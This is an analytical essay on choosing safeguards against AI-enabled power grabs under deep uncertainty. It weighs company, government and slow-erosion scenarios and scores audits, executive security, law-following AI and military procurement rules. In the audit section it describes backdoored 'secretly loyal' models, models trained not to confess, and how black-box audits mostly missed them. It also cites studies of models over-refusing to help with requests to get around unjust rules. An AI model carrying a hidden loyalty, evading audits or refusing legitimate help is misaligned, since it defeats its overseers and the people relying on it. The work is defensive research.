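# Choosing safeguards against AI power concentration under deep uncertainty: robust measures, hedged portfolios and concentrated bets

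## The decision and why forecasts alone do not settle it

Advanced AI could let a small group of people gain control over everyone else and keep it. Researchers in AI governance have proposed many safeguards, meaning measures intended to make a seizure or entrenchment of power less likely or less lasting. They include audits that search AI models for hidden loyalties, rules on how armies buy AI, disclosure duties for AI companies and protection for whistleblowers. A hypothetical funder with $10 million to give cannot afford to support them all, and its advisers do not agree on a forecast of who might seize power. One worries about the head of an AI company, another about a president and a third about a foreign autocracy, while a fourth expects no seizure but fears a slow decay of institutions.

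Extreme power concentration here means a small group using AI to gain durable, unchecked control over everyone else. An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of state power in which AI systems do work that once required many people to cooperate. Entrenchment means using law, force, surveillance or dependence to make existing power very hard to remove.

A coup and extreme power concentration can each happen without the other. Rose Hadshar notes in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* that no single institution today makes all the important decisions. A coup in one country might therefore be only a step towards extreme concentration. A company could also grow rich enough to bypass governments without staging a coup. Either way, AI could make the result far harder to undo than an ordinary dictatorship. If machines do all the economic and military work, strikes and uprisings would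 put little pressure on rulers. A government run by AI systems could keep serving a ruler's aims after the ruler's death, and a regime with no remaining rivals would face no threat from outside.

### The people who could refuse

So far, anyone who wanted to seize a state has needed soldiers to hold the buildings, officials to carry out orders and a workforce to keep the money coming in, and any of them could refuse. The number who take an active part can be very small. 80,000 Hours cites 60 troops in Dahomey in 1967 and 10 soldiers in Ghana in 1981. But a force that size wins only if the rest of the army stays out of it, for example because soldiers fear bloodshed or don't know what is going on. Plotters can rarely count on that in mature democracies. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that soldiers there stay loyal to democratic institutions and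 expect their comrades to do the same.

If AI could do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, someone seeking power would no longer need their cooperation. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar said that launching a coup, invading a country or running Amazon all take large numbers of willing people, which "puts a limit on how crazy your project can be". Hadshar expects AI to remove that limit. AI could also remove a check on rulers after a coup, because a new ruler could use it to replace even the supporters who helped.

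Developers could try to build the refusal back in. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), published by the AI company Anthropic, describes how its model Claude should behave. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the California Law Review, quotes a passage comparing Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. Claude should likewise refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. Such a rule might not hold against the people who control the training. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many protections on the way to a coup, though a government could not rewrite some of them alone, such as the terms on which a company supplies it with AI.

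The Forethought report, published in April 2025, names three things that would drive the danger up:

- Singular loyalties: an AI workforce openly obeys one leader or a few. A head of state could insist, as commander-in-chief, that military robots follow presidential orders, and a rushed deployment could leave unclear what the robots do when an order is illegal.
- Secret loyalties: AI systems appear to serve an institution while working for somebody else. A chief executive could have one generation of AI plant the loyalty in the next, and so on until an army deploys the result.
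- Exclusive access: only a handful of people can use the most capable systems for hacking, weapons design or political strategy, while everyone else makes do with weaker ones.

Each driver makes the others worse. AI systems that openly obey a chief executive can plant secret loyalties in their successors, and if the company is far enough ahead, outside auditors may lack the tools to find them. The drivers also need different safeguards. Secret loyalties become most dangerous once governments and armies deploy the AI. A procurement rule could keep disloyal systems out of the army, but it would not stop a group with exclusive access to AI, which might design and build its own weapons in secret.

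All of this depends on AI surpassing top human experts in the skills that matter for seizing power. Forethought described such AI as far beyond the systems of early 2025.

### Risk, ambiguity and deep uncertainty

A funder could forecast which route to power is most likely, estimate what each safeguard would achieve on that route, and fund the most effective one. How well this works depends on what the funder does not know.

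Under risk, the probabilities are known or can be estimated from a good record. Conventional coups come close to meeting this condition. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, over three a year, and an insurer covering factories in coup-prone countries could use a record like that to set a premium.

Under ambiguity, we know the possible outcomes and how they come about, but we don't know their probabilities, or know them only within a range. Opinion polls are an example. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) reports that recent American election polls commonly have response rates below 2 percent. Suppose that exactly 2 percent of voters answer, and that 55 percent of those favour one candidate. Without any assumption about the silent voters, the candidate's support could be as low as 1.1 percent (0.02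 × 0.55, if every silent voter is opposed) or as high as 99.1 percent (if every silent voter is in favour). Polling more people at the same response rate would not narrow this range. Narrowing it would require a different kind of data or an assumption about the people who did not answer.

Under deep uncertainty, the parties do not know, or do not agree on, the probabilities or the model linking actions to results. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) gives an example from climate policy. It compares 100 structures for the models that connect emissions, climate and the economy. The method averages over uncertain parameters within each structure, much as an insurer would, but does not average across the structures because there is no strong consensus on how probable each one is.

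AI-enabled power concentration resembles the climate case but is, if anything, harder to forecast, since nobody has built the 100 models. No AI-enabled coup has taken place, and the record of conventional coups is a poor guide because coups are rare in mature democracies due to the loyalty of human soldiers, a safeguard that automation would remove.

Experts also disagree about how AI could concentrate power, and such disagreements are harder to average than disagreements about numbers. 80,000 Hours distinguishes deliberate power grabs, economic forces that make a few actors rich enough to sway or ignore governments, and "epistemic interference", meaning the erosion of most people's ability to understand events and organise in response. The experts it consulted disagree about which matters most. Even people who agree that deliberate grabs are the main danger disagree about whether to watch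 company heads or heads of state.

80,000 Hours knew of only a few dozen people working on AI power concentration in 2025, not all of them full time, and said that nobody yet knows what works because so few have tried anything. So the funder lacks good estimates of both what the safeguards do and which scenario is coming. Regulators of AI in general have a similar problem because, according to *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025), neither technologists nor policymakers can reliably predict what AI systems will be able to do or what harm they will cause.

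Forecasts can still settle the choice if every forecast in dispute points to the same grant. Suppose the danger can come only from a company, with probability *p*, or from a government, with probability 1 − *p*. One safeguard reduces the risk by an amount *a* if the danger comes from a company, and a rival safeguard reduces it by *b* if the danger comes from a government. Neither helps in the other case. On average the company safeguard does more good when *pa* > (1 − *p*)*b*, which is the same as *p* > *b*/(*a* + *b*). If *a* is nine times *b*, the threshold is 10 percent, so two advisers who put *p* at 40 and 60 percent would both fund the company safeguard. If *a* equals *b*, the threshold is 50 percent, and the same two advisers would give the 10 million dollars to different safeguards. For real safeguards against power concentration, *a* and *b* are guesses too, so the advisers can disagree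 about the threshold as well as about *p*.

The funder cannot avoid judgement, because whatever it funds will imply some guesses for *p*, *a* and *b*, and refusing to state them only hides the judgement. A committed Bayesian would therefore tell the funder to write down its best guesses and act on them. But a best guess can be a very strong assumption, and under Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility", the stronger the assumptions behind a conclusion, the less credible the conclusion. Dominitz and Manski apply this principle to the practice of filling gaps in data with a subjective prior (a probability chosen before seeing the evidence). They think such priors commonly have little credible basis. The need for judgement does not by itself justify basing the whole budget on one number when a modest change in that number would reverse the grant.

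Waiting for a forecast before acting also causes practical problems. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that "predict-then-act" planning breaks down under deep uncertainty through either gridlock, when the parties cannot agree on assumptions, or overconfidence, when they agree on assumptions that turn out to be wrong. A funder's board could fail in either way, by commissioning forecasts until it is too late to act usefully or by adopting the view of its most persuasive adviser.

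### Three ways to spend the money

A scenario is a description of one way the transition to advanced AI could go. A concentrated bet spends all or most of the 10 million dollars on the safeguard that is best in one scenario. A cross-cutting measure is a single safeguard that helps at least somewhat in every scenario considered. A hedged portfolio splits the budget among safeguards chosen so that one works in scenarios where another fails.

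Cross-cutting measures and hedged portfolios both avoid staking everything on one forecast, but only a hedged portfolio can include a measure that does harm in some scenarios. For example, 80,000 Hours warns that more government oversight of AI companies might make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. Oversight with that effect would not be cross-cutting, but it could still belong in a hedged portfolio alongside a grant for limits on how officials may use AI, provided that grant makes up for the damage.

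The three strategies also fail in different ways. If the funder spends everything on a robust measure, such as a disclosure law, and companies learn to evade it, protection drops in every scenario. In a portfolio, the work on military procurement continues even if an audit project fails. But each project gets only part of the money, and some may achieve little below a certain size. A concentrated bet avoids that problem but has a larger one, because the whole grant may achieve nothing if the danger comes from somewhere else.

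There may not be many cross-cutting measures to choose from. In *New 80k problem profile*, a forum post introducing the 80,000 Hours article, Hadshar remarked that people often work on interventions that help with only one threat model (one account of how the harm comes about). Hadshar added that this may be fine if the threat models happen to matter equally. Otherwise, one of them may deserve most of the effort, or there may be cross-cutting interventions that hold up better under uncertainty.

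Forethought's list of eight candidate rules for the legitimate use of AI illustrates this. Six of the rules each target a single path to a coup, and two are labelled "cross-cutting": that AI systems should follow the law, and that general intellectual and strategic capabilities should be widely shared. Whether even these rules count as cross-cutting depends on which scenarios are considered. Requiring AI to follow the law could obstruct several kinds of coup but do little about a company that becomes dominant by lawful means.

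Hadshar suggests transparency about who is using which AI capabilities, and with how much compute (computing power), as a promising cross-cutting measure, but does not test the idea. A company head, a president and a slowly forming oligarchy would all need capable AI and the compute to run it, so disclosure could expose any of them. However, disclosure stops nobody by itself. It works only while courts, legislators, rivals or the public can still act on what they learn, and that ability gradually weakens in the scenario of slow institutional decay.

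Very little published work applies formal methods for deep uncertainty to this choice. Climate economists have used these methods since at least 2012, as *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) describes. The closest work in AI governance is probably Mengesha's, which recommends robust decision making, a method from the research institute RAND that tests options over many possible futures to find where each fails and then improves them. But Mengesha's subject is how companies and governments should coordinate when efforts to prevent AI accidents and misuse fail. In RAND's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) urge the United States to prioritise measures that avert strategic disaster whatever course advanced AI takes, a similar approach but one concerned with national strategy. In *Tactical and Operational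 Exploratory Modeling for AI Governance*, Drescher (2026) proposed building software to test AI policies against tens of thousands of simulated futures, and knew of no one already doing so. A funder who uses these methods for power concentration will therefore be applying general tools to a new case, and will have to supply most of the numbers by judgement.

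## Listing the scenarios and judging how likely they are

The funder needs a list of scenarios before it can compare safeguards across them. The list should be short enough to score by hand, and each scenario should call for a different grant.

Scenario writers often combine a few features of the future that could go either way. Brandt and Segal, of the Council on Foreign Relations, combined two such features to get four possible worlds for 2035 and plotted experts' answers on the grid. The European think tank CFG also started from two variables, including whether automated AI research makes capabilities grow rapidly, and arrived at five scenarios. CFG presents these as plausible paths, not predictions.

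A funder has a narrower purpose, so it should distinguish scenarios only by features that change which safeguards work. One is who acts, because an elected leader already commands the army, while a company leader has to overcome the state. The speed of AI progress matters because a sudden jump could give one actor a decisive lead before any legislature has passed a law. Intent also matters, because an audit for hidden loyalties can expose a plot but will find nothing if power is concentrating without one.

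Three possible actors (a company leader, an elected leader and a foreign autocrat), two speeds, and a yes or no on intent make twelve combinations. Most of them are duplicates from a funder's point of view:

- The six combinations without intent all call for measures that keep citizens' votes, work and understanding of events valuable, whoever happens to benefit. They make one scenario.
- An elected leader who moves quickly and one who takes ten years both need an obedient AI workforce inside the state. Rules on how the state buys and instructs AI would obstruct either, so these two also make one scenario. The two combinations with a foreign autocrat merge in the same way.
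- A company leader who plots while AI improves slowly has rivals close behind and a government with time to react. Such a leader would probably fall back on lobbying and on customers' dependence, as the rivals would too. This case belongs with the ones without intent, which leaves only the fast version as a separate company scenario.

That leaves four scenarios. The same test removes a coup by generals from the list. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview, Davidson separates military coups, in which officers take power, from executive coups, in which a sitting head of state removes the checks on their power one by one. Historically these are very different events, but once robots do the work of soldiers, both depend on whom the robots obey, so a grant for law-abiding military AI would cover both.

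Each surviving scenario needs enough detail to score a safeguard in it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a useful standard. Concentration alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, so a pathway has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available correction mechanisms fail. "AI companies become very rich" is not yet a scenario, because it explains neither. The failure of correction mechanisms matters most to a funder, since most safeguards are meant to repair one of them.

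### The four scenarios

The running example uses these:

- Company grab: the leader of an AI company uses a large technical lead to take control of a state or make it powerless, for example by planting secret loyalties in AI that the army later deploys. Correction fails because nobody outside the company can tell whom the AI serves until it acts.
- Government grab: an elected leader, perhaps with an AI company's help, uses AI to escape the control of courts, legislature and voters. Correction fails because AI has replaced the officials and soldiers who might have refused.
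- Slow erosion: economic dependence on AI and weakened public understanding leave a few people in charge, with no single plotter. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a United States that still holds elections, which go to whichever candidate offers the nicest material benefits. Behind the scenes a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what people believe. Correction fails because most people are getting richer and see nothing to correct.
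- Autocracy overtakes: a foreign autocracy builds better AI than the democracies and uses its lead to dominate them. Correction fails because the democracies' courts and voters have no hold over it.

For convenience, the funder sets the fourth scenario aside for now. Its advisers have mostly proposed measures that work inside a democracy, and these are easier to compare on the three domestic scenarios. The funder will have to include the fourth scenario when it stress-tests the result.

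Real cases will not fit these categories so neatly. One of the 272 specialists polled for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) imagined the three largest AI corporations selling their data to a government that uses it for surveillance. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) describes officials who keep their formal authority while AI infrastructure determines which policies are feasible. It is unclear whether to class such cases as a company grab, a government grab or slow erosion. An adviser who lists one under two headings counts its probability twice, so the total is too high.

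A simple rule avoids this. If a head of government knowingly takes part in the plot, the case is a government grab. If a company leader plots without a head of government, it is a company grab. If nobody plots, it is slow erosion. Under this rule, the officials who keep only their signatures are victims of slow erosion, unless a company leader deliberately made them dependent. The rule works for dividing up probabilities in advance, but it would be harder to apply as events unfold, because intentions are hard to see and plotters can change their route. Hadshar's *New 80k problem profile* reports a related complaint that most takeovers would involve both humans and AI systems seeking power, so it would be unclear at the time which of them was taking over.

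Another error is to build the list around a favourite story. 80,000 Hours illustrates AI power concentration with a story led by a company, but warns that there are many other routes. An adviser who forgot the warning might list three scenarios led by a chief executive, who plants secret loyalties, hacks the army's weapons or builds a private robot force, and only one led by a president, who stages a coup. If the adviser weighted all four equally, company leaders would account for 75 percent of the danger only because the adviser had thought about them in more detail. Merging scenarios that call for the same grants removes some of this bias, but it doesn't add scenarios that nobody thought of.

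### The estimate of November 2026

To weight the scenarios, the funder can start with an estimate from Forethought's newsletter. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), which the newsletter carried on 26 November 2026, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23 percent.

That figure assumes that superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) arrives this century and that someone solves the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. The second assumption excludes futures in which AI takes over for itself, and it means that anyone who gets control of an AI workforce has a loyal one. To get an overall probability, the funder would have to multiply 23 percent by the chance that both assumptions hold, then add any risk that remains if either fails. If that chance were 50 percent, the result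 would be about 12 percent before adding the remaining risk.

Heads of government play a part in more than half of this risk. nonplus rates two routes as the largest: an autocracy pulls ahead of the democracies in AI (the example's "autocracy overtakes"), or the elected head of a democracy joins forces with a leading AI company (one form of "government grab"). Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8 percent. The figure is low mainly because the government of the company's own country can notice the company's growing power and stop it.

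The 23 percent estimate also depends on its threshold of 25 people. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* sets no such number. It requires that a single actor or small group severely disempower a majority of people in a way that becomes "structurally entrenched". A ruling group of 200 people could meet that definition and still fall outside the estimate. Slow erosion seems especially likely to end with a group that large, so the estimate is probably a worse guide to it than to the two grabs.

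### The case for other weights

Whether 8 percent is too low for company leaders depends largely on how well governments can see what companies are doing and whether they would act on it. Governments have strong means to act, even against a leading AI company. In June 2026 a US Commerce Department order barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic complied by shutting the models off for every customer until the controls ended on 30 June (Gunitsky 2026, *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*).

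It has to know when to use it, though, and secret loyalties would hide the threat until late. A company leader taking this route would sell the government AI that was secretly loyal to the leader. Davidson told AXRP that it could be enough for 10 percent of military AI systems to be secretly loyal to the plotters if the other 90 percent did nothing in a constitutional crisis. The plotters could then seize power before the country could respond.

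The government might also be unwilling to act. When CFR surveyed 350 experts on the future of AI, one of their top concerns was regulatory capture, in which AI labs gain power over the governments meant to oversee them. This supports giving companies more weight, but it is weak evidence for a company grab in particular. A captured regulator might let a company grow rich, which is a step in slow erosion, without helping its leader seize power.

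The case for putting government first rests partly on history. Davidson notes that mature democracies have been robust against military coups but much less so against executive ones, and cites Venezuela's path from a healthy democracy to authoritarian rule and the removal of checks and balances in Hungary. AI would help a leader on that path. If only the leader's circle had powerful AI, it would have an advantage over its opponents in every political manoeuvre, and it would no longer need an ideology to win over the many supporters whom AI could replace. Davidson adds that current US law might allow military robots to be programmed to follow the head of state, and a company leader has no comparable starting point.

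Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier give the best reason to doubt that rulers will benefit so much. They argue in *Foreign Affairs* that a dictator who automates the bureaucracy comes to depend on the engineers who maintain the AI. The engineers decide which threats the ruler sees, and could quietly delay a warning during a revolt. Russia's treatment of its technical workers suggests that regimes already feel this dependence. After invading Ukraine in 2022, the government deferred their conscription and subsidised their mortgages. Most autocracies would also have to rent frontier AI from abroad. For example, OpenAI and Oracle will operate the giant data centre in Abu Dhabi that is central to the United Arab Emirates' AI plans.

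This argument applies to both government grab and autocracy overtakes, and it shifts some probability towards the companies that supply the AI. But it depends on AI systems continuing to need human engineers, which Gunitsky expects for the foreseeable future. The November estimate is for a world with superintelligence, where AI could presumably do the maintenance too, so Gunitsky's argument is most relevant to the years before then.

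Others expect power to concentrate without anyone plotting it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests only because they needed humans to take part. As machines come to outcompete people in almost every role, companies and governments will face pressure to use fewer people, and those that resist will lose out to those that don't. People could try to protect their place in the economy through politics, but the companies that gain from replacing them would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion.

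If this is right, 20 percent could be too low for slow erosion, since the process requires no conspiracy and might happen even under a government that stopped every coup. There are two reasons to be cautious about raising it. First, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume, explicitly or implicitly, that AI progress continues uninterrupted. An erosion severe enough to damage the economy or provoke a revolt might interrupt it. Second, Kulveit and colleagues are also concerned with humanity as a whole losing influence, possibly to systems that no person controls. That would be a catastrophe, but not extreme power concentration as defined here, so the funder should count only the versions in which a small group ends up in charge.

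Economic forces could produce such a group more directly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that countries or companies at the technological frontier could turn a temporary advantage into permanent dominance by seizing sources of power that nobody has yet exploited. CFG expects power to gather around whoever controls the supply chain, including chip suppliers and data centre owners as well as AI developers. One expert in the 272-person study thought centralisation was already under way, citing the share of the S&P 500 made up by its ten largest companies, most of which are now AI companies. High share prices show that the first step of the scenario is happening, but they don't amount to unchecked control and are weak evidence about whether correction would fail.

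### What gut estimates can support

All of these positions rest on judgement. The November estimate openly gives wide ranges and mixes gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Such a model can make guesses consistent with one another, but it adds no evidence about coups that have never happened.

Breaking a route into steps can even make the estimate less stable. Suppose a company's power grab requires four steps to succeed, and an adviser gives each a 50 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened. The probability of the whole route is then 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent. With 60 percent at each step it is 13 percent, and with 40 percent it is below 3 percent. Few people could say whether their gut feeling was 40 or 60 percent, but that difference changes the result fivefold.

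So the funder can reasonably conclude from the estimate that the danger deserves money and that neither companies nor governments can be ignored. The estimate also helps locate disagreements, such as whether a government would notice a company's plot in time. But it is too uncertain about whether a government power grab is more likely than a company one to justify a $10 million choice between them.

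For this reason the running example uses two illustrative sets of beliefs, held by two advisers. Each set gives the probability of each scenario, assuming that extreme power concentration comes about through one of the three. The overall probability of extreme power concentration would matter to someone choosing between this problem and malaria, but it does not affect the comparison between safeguards, because it would scale the expected value of each by the same factor.

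Both advisers give slow erosion a probability of 20 percent. No published figure supports that number. Using it for both advisers keeps slow erosion in the calculation and limits their disagreement to companies and governments. A reader persuaded by Kulveit and colleagues has reason to raise it.

The first adviser divides the other 80 percent according to the November estimate. Company leaders account for 8 of its 23 points and everything else for 15. Dividing 80 in that ratio gives about 28 and 52, which the adviser rounds to 30 for a company grab and 50 for a government grab.

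This calculation favors government grab, because its 15 points include the autocracy that the example holds in reserve. If that autocracy were worth 5 points, removing it would change the split to about 44 for government grab and 36 for the company scenario. If it were worth 7, each would get 40. Double counting would raise the company share. If the partnership between a head of government and a company were worth 4 points, and the adviser counted it under both headings, the company share of the total would rise from 35 percent (8 of 23) to 44 percent (12 of 27).

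The second adviser doubts that a government would notice a company's plot in time or want to stop it, and so swaps the two figures.

| Scenario | First adviser | Second adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Company grab | 30% | 50% |
| Government grab | 50% | 30% |
| Slow erosion | 20% | 20% |

The gap between the two advisers matters for some grants and not for others. Suppose one safeguard works only against company grabs and another works only against government grabs. The first adviser prefers the company safeguard only if it is more than 5/3 times as effective in its own scenario as the government safeguard is in its own. The second prefers it if it is more than 3/5 times as effective. The advisers choose differently if the ratio is between 3/5 and 5/3. Outside that range they agree, so the funder doesn't need to settle which kind of grab is more likely.

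Neither set makes its leading scenario likely in the everyday sense. In the November estimate, everything except the company routes totals 15 points, so even the largest single route must be below 15 percent, before allowing for the chance that superintelligence never arrives or that alignment fails. The first adviser's 50 percent for government grab is a share of a danger that may well not materialise. If it does, that adviser's figures make it equally likely to come from somewhere else.

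## Scoring each safeguard in each scenario

The funder's $10 million will not put a safeguard in place across the AI industry. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, which closed in July 2026, gave an expected range of $100,000 to $2 million a year for typical starting grants. At the top of that range, the money could support five teams for one year. The teams could develop audit methods, draft procurement rules or press for a law, but companies and governments would still have to adopt the results. A payoff score therefore combines a guess about how well a safeguard would work once adopted with a guess about how much the grant would improve its chances of adoption.

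A score can also fall below zero, because some measures that hold back one would-be ruler help another.

### Audits for secret loyalties

Auditors can look for a secret loyalty in a model's behaviour (a black-box audit), in its internal workings (a white-box audit) or in its training data. Forethought proposes also giving them the training code and its change history, since a well-hidden loyalty may require unusual code.

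*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes a real incident that came close to being a secret loyalty. In July 2025, Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, turned out to consult Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said the behavior was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested black-box audits on models that they had made secretly loyal to one politician. The models acted like ordinary assistants unless a user held extreme views that could serve the politician. The auditors tried five techniques, including direct questioning and having the model write both sides of a conversation, and collected 30 responses for each technique, model and level of prior knowledge. When they didn't know whom the models served, they found nothing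 in 3,150 responses, even if they knew what triggered the loyalty. Once they knew the politician, direct questioning exposed one model in 17 percent of responses (5 of 30), and no other combination did better than 13 percent. When auditors knew both the politician and the trigger, ordinary models sometimes gave loyal-looking answers too, and the smallest ordinary model did so in 70 percent of automated audits.

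The poisoning was easier to detect in the training data. Lamerton and Roger had an AI monitor rate 100 random training transcripts for how concerning they looked. When one in eight transcripts was poisoned, five of the seven that got the top rating were poisoned. When one in 32 was poisoned, one of the three top-rated transcripts was. A random 100 would contain about 12 poisoned transcripts in the first case and three in the second, so the top rating probably missed more than half of them, but one flagged poisoned transcript is enough to start an investigation. These counts are too small to give a reliable detection rate, and a more sophisticated attacker might disguise the data.

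*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used more varied targets. Each of its 56 models was trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, then trained further not to confess. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what it was hiding. With ordinary conversation alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool, which uses a second model to generate many different prompts, raised this to 58 percent. For the type of model hardest to audit, the average across all tools was 22.2 percent. Tools that read a model's internal activity helped on some models but did worse than the best prompting tools.

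In an earlier contest, three of four human teams found a hidden objective, as Sheshadri and colleagues recount. The team that failed had only black-box access, according to Forethought.

It is hard to say how well these rates predict a real audit. The investigator in AuditBench was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and an auditor could now use a much stronger one. But Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours added by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely. A company leader with a large technical lead could also put far more effort into concealment than these researchers did. Still, the experiments suggest that outsiders who can only talk to a model will probably miss a narrow loyalty, so part of an audit grant should go towards getting access to training data.

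*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* emphasises that a secret loyalty has to serve somebody in particular. This gives auditors an advantage, because they can draw up a list of suspects and test each one. But the number of audits grows quickly. Testing 20 suspects with 50 possible triggers, and 20 runs for each pair, would take 20,000 audits.

Audits help most against a power grab by a company, which may depend on the army buying AI that secretly serves the company. They would help less against a head of government, who can openly order AI systems to obey, leaving no hidden loyalty to find. Nobody is plotting in the slow erosion scenario, but an audit might still show that popular AI advisers favour their makers. Audits could backfire mainly by creating false confidence, if an army deploys a model because it passed a test that misses most narrow loyalties.

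### Security that binds executives

Security measures try to stop anyone from planting a loyalty. Most companies' controls are designed to stop outsiders and ordinary employees. Executives are harder to stop because they can often override the controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence the internal review, as Banerjee and Aarne (2026) explain in *AI Integrity*. They cite Theranos, Enron and the Volkswagen emissions fraud as examples of what can happen when company leaders are not accountable.

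Forethought recommends dividing the work of training a model among separate teams, so that no single person controls every stage, and having several people review all the code. A company can also compute a digital fingerprint of the finished model and store copies in several places. If anyone later alters the model, its fingerprint will no longer match the stored copies. But this check cannot detect a loyalty the model already had when the company computed the fingerprint. Separate teams also offer little protection if they all consist of AI systems that obey the chief executive, so Forethought would keep different groups of humans in charge of different stages even after AI could do all the work.

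Like audits, these measures mainly obstruct a power grab by a company. They also slow research, and the logs they produce could be used against the company in court, so executives have defensible reasons to remove them. The measures could become harmful if the state controlled them. Longview Philanthropy asks applicants working on fingerprints, training logs and similar tools to consider that a state could use them to control how companies train models.

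### AI that follows the law

Law-following AI is meant to replace the check provided by soldiers and officials who might have refused an order. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) summarises a proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues that AI agents should refuse to take illegal actions, even when those actions would benefit the people they work for.

Today's models are some way from this. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) sent 24 models requests from users who wanted to gain power by taking it from someone else. The models refused 23.6 percent of these requests overall, 13.8 percent when an individual would lose power and 41.3 percent when a whole society would. Refusing everything would be the wrong goal, since the requests named no illegal means and taking a rival's job can be lawful, but the models helped with most requests to take power from a society. There was no detectable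 difference in how often they refused power grabs by newcomers and by users who were already dominant.

The experiment used single messages and switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which might have changed some answers. It was also easier than the real task in one respect, because each user openly stated a goal, while a real plotter could divide the work into harmless-looking pieces. Forethought therefore recommends that companies log how people use their models and review the patterns over many sessions.

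Models can also obey rules too readily. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison and Manuali (2026) asked 18 model configurations to help people get around rules that were unjust, absurd, imposed by an illegitimate authority or open to justified exceptions. The models refused 75.4 percent of these requests. In most cases they engaged with the reasons to think the rule was indefensible but still declined to help.

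That tendency would suit a ruler who writes the rules. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models and found that the Chinese ones were more likely to refuse a political request about China than the same request about a foreign or fictional country. They refused especially often when asked to help people organise, even for peaceful action in support of the government. Liu and colleagues cannot tell whether regulation, training data or the developers' own choices caused this. Whatever the cause, the results show that a model's refusals can reflect an authoritarian state's priorities.

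Law-following AI would therefore protect best against a leader who has to break the law to take power. It would protect less against one who changes the law first, and least against slow erosion, where most steps are legal. It also has gaps when a company grabs power, since planting a secret loyalty may not be illegal. One of Longview's open questions is what a model should do with an order that looks valid but that it expects a court to strike down. A coup could succeed before the court hears the case if the model obeys, but refusing would mean that AI systems overrule elected officials based on a prediction.

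### Limits on government and military AI

Other rules would limit what the state can do with AI even when the AI is obedient. Forethought suggests that no one person should command enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup. Separate officers could each control a small group of weapons, or large groups could require approval from several people, with a court able to veto unlawful orders. More tentatively, Forethought suggests barring autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens. It also proposes an off-switch that does not depend on the AI's judgement. However, whoever seized the switch could disarm the defenders.

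Civilian AI also needs limits. Rules could bar government AI from serving partisan interests. Longview Philanthropy would support work on treating officials' AI chat logs as public records that must be kept, so that legislatures and inspectors can see what officials asked the AI to do.

Forethought also wants armies to buy AI from several suppliers, so that secret loyalties in one company's AI would not be enough for a coup. Political scientists have studied a human version of this idea. James Quinlivan's *Coup-Proofing* (1999) describes how Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria maintained armed forces parallel to the regular army, along with overlapping security agencies that watched the army and one another. Using data on security forces in 110 countries over 50 years, Erica De Bruin's *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020) finds that coup attempts are less likely to succeed against rulers who use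 this practice, called counterbalancing. But counterbalancing can also provoke new attempts by making the regular army resentful, and having rival forces can turn a coup into a civil war.

The main benefit would carry over to AI only if the suppliers were independent. Three robot makers that all use the same company's model amount to one supplier. But adding independent suppliers makes it more likely that plotters will control part of the robot army. Suppose the same plotters have a 10 percent chance of compromising each supplier. With one supplier, they have a 10 percent chance of controlling the whole army. With three independent suppliers, their chance of controlling all of it falls to 0.1 percent, but their chance of controlling at least a third rises to 27 percent (1 − 0.9³). A third might be enough for a coup if the other two thirds would stand aside during the crisis, and in that case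 adding suppliers would have made a coup easier. A rule requiring several suppliers therefore needs a second rule about how the uncompromised systems should respond to an illegal seizure of power.

It is less clear whether the side effects would carry over. Robots would presumably not resent their rivals, though their commanders might. Civil war could be a greater danger than with human soldiers, who sometimes stay out of a coup because they fear bloodshed.

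Counterbalancing also protects whoever is already in charge. In a government grab the ruler is the plotter, so an extra force that answers to the ruler would help the ruler seize power. De Bruin's findings support using the several-supplier rule against a company grab or a mutiny, but they provide little evidence about an elected leader who removes the checks on their own power. Dividing control among officers, courts and legislators is better protection in that case.

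### Transparency and whistleblowers

Forethought argues that transparency about who uses which AI, and with how much compute, should extend to systems that a company uses only internally, because these will design the next generation. Outsiders who knew that a large, unexplained amount of compute was being used for weapons design could ask questions before the weapons existed. Disclosure could also reveal that a president's office was using AI to find damaging information about judges, or that a few companies' systems were drafting most of a country's laws.

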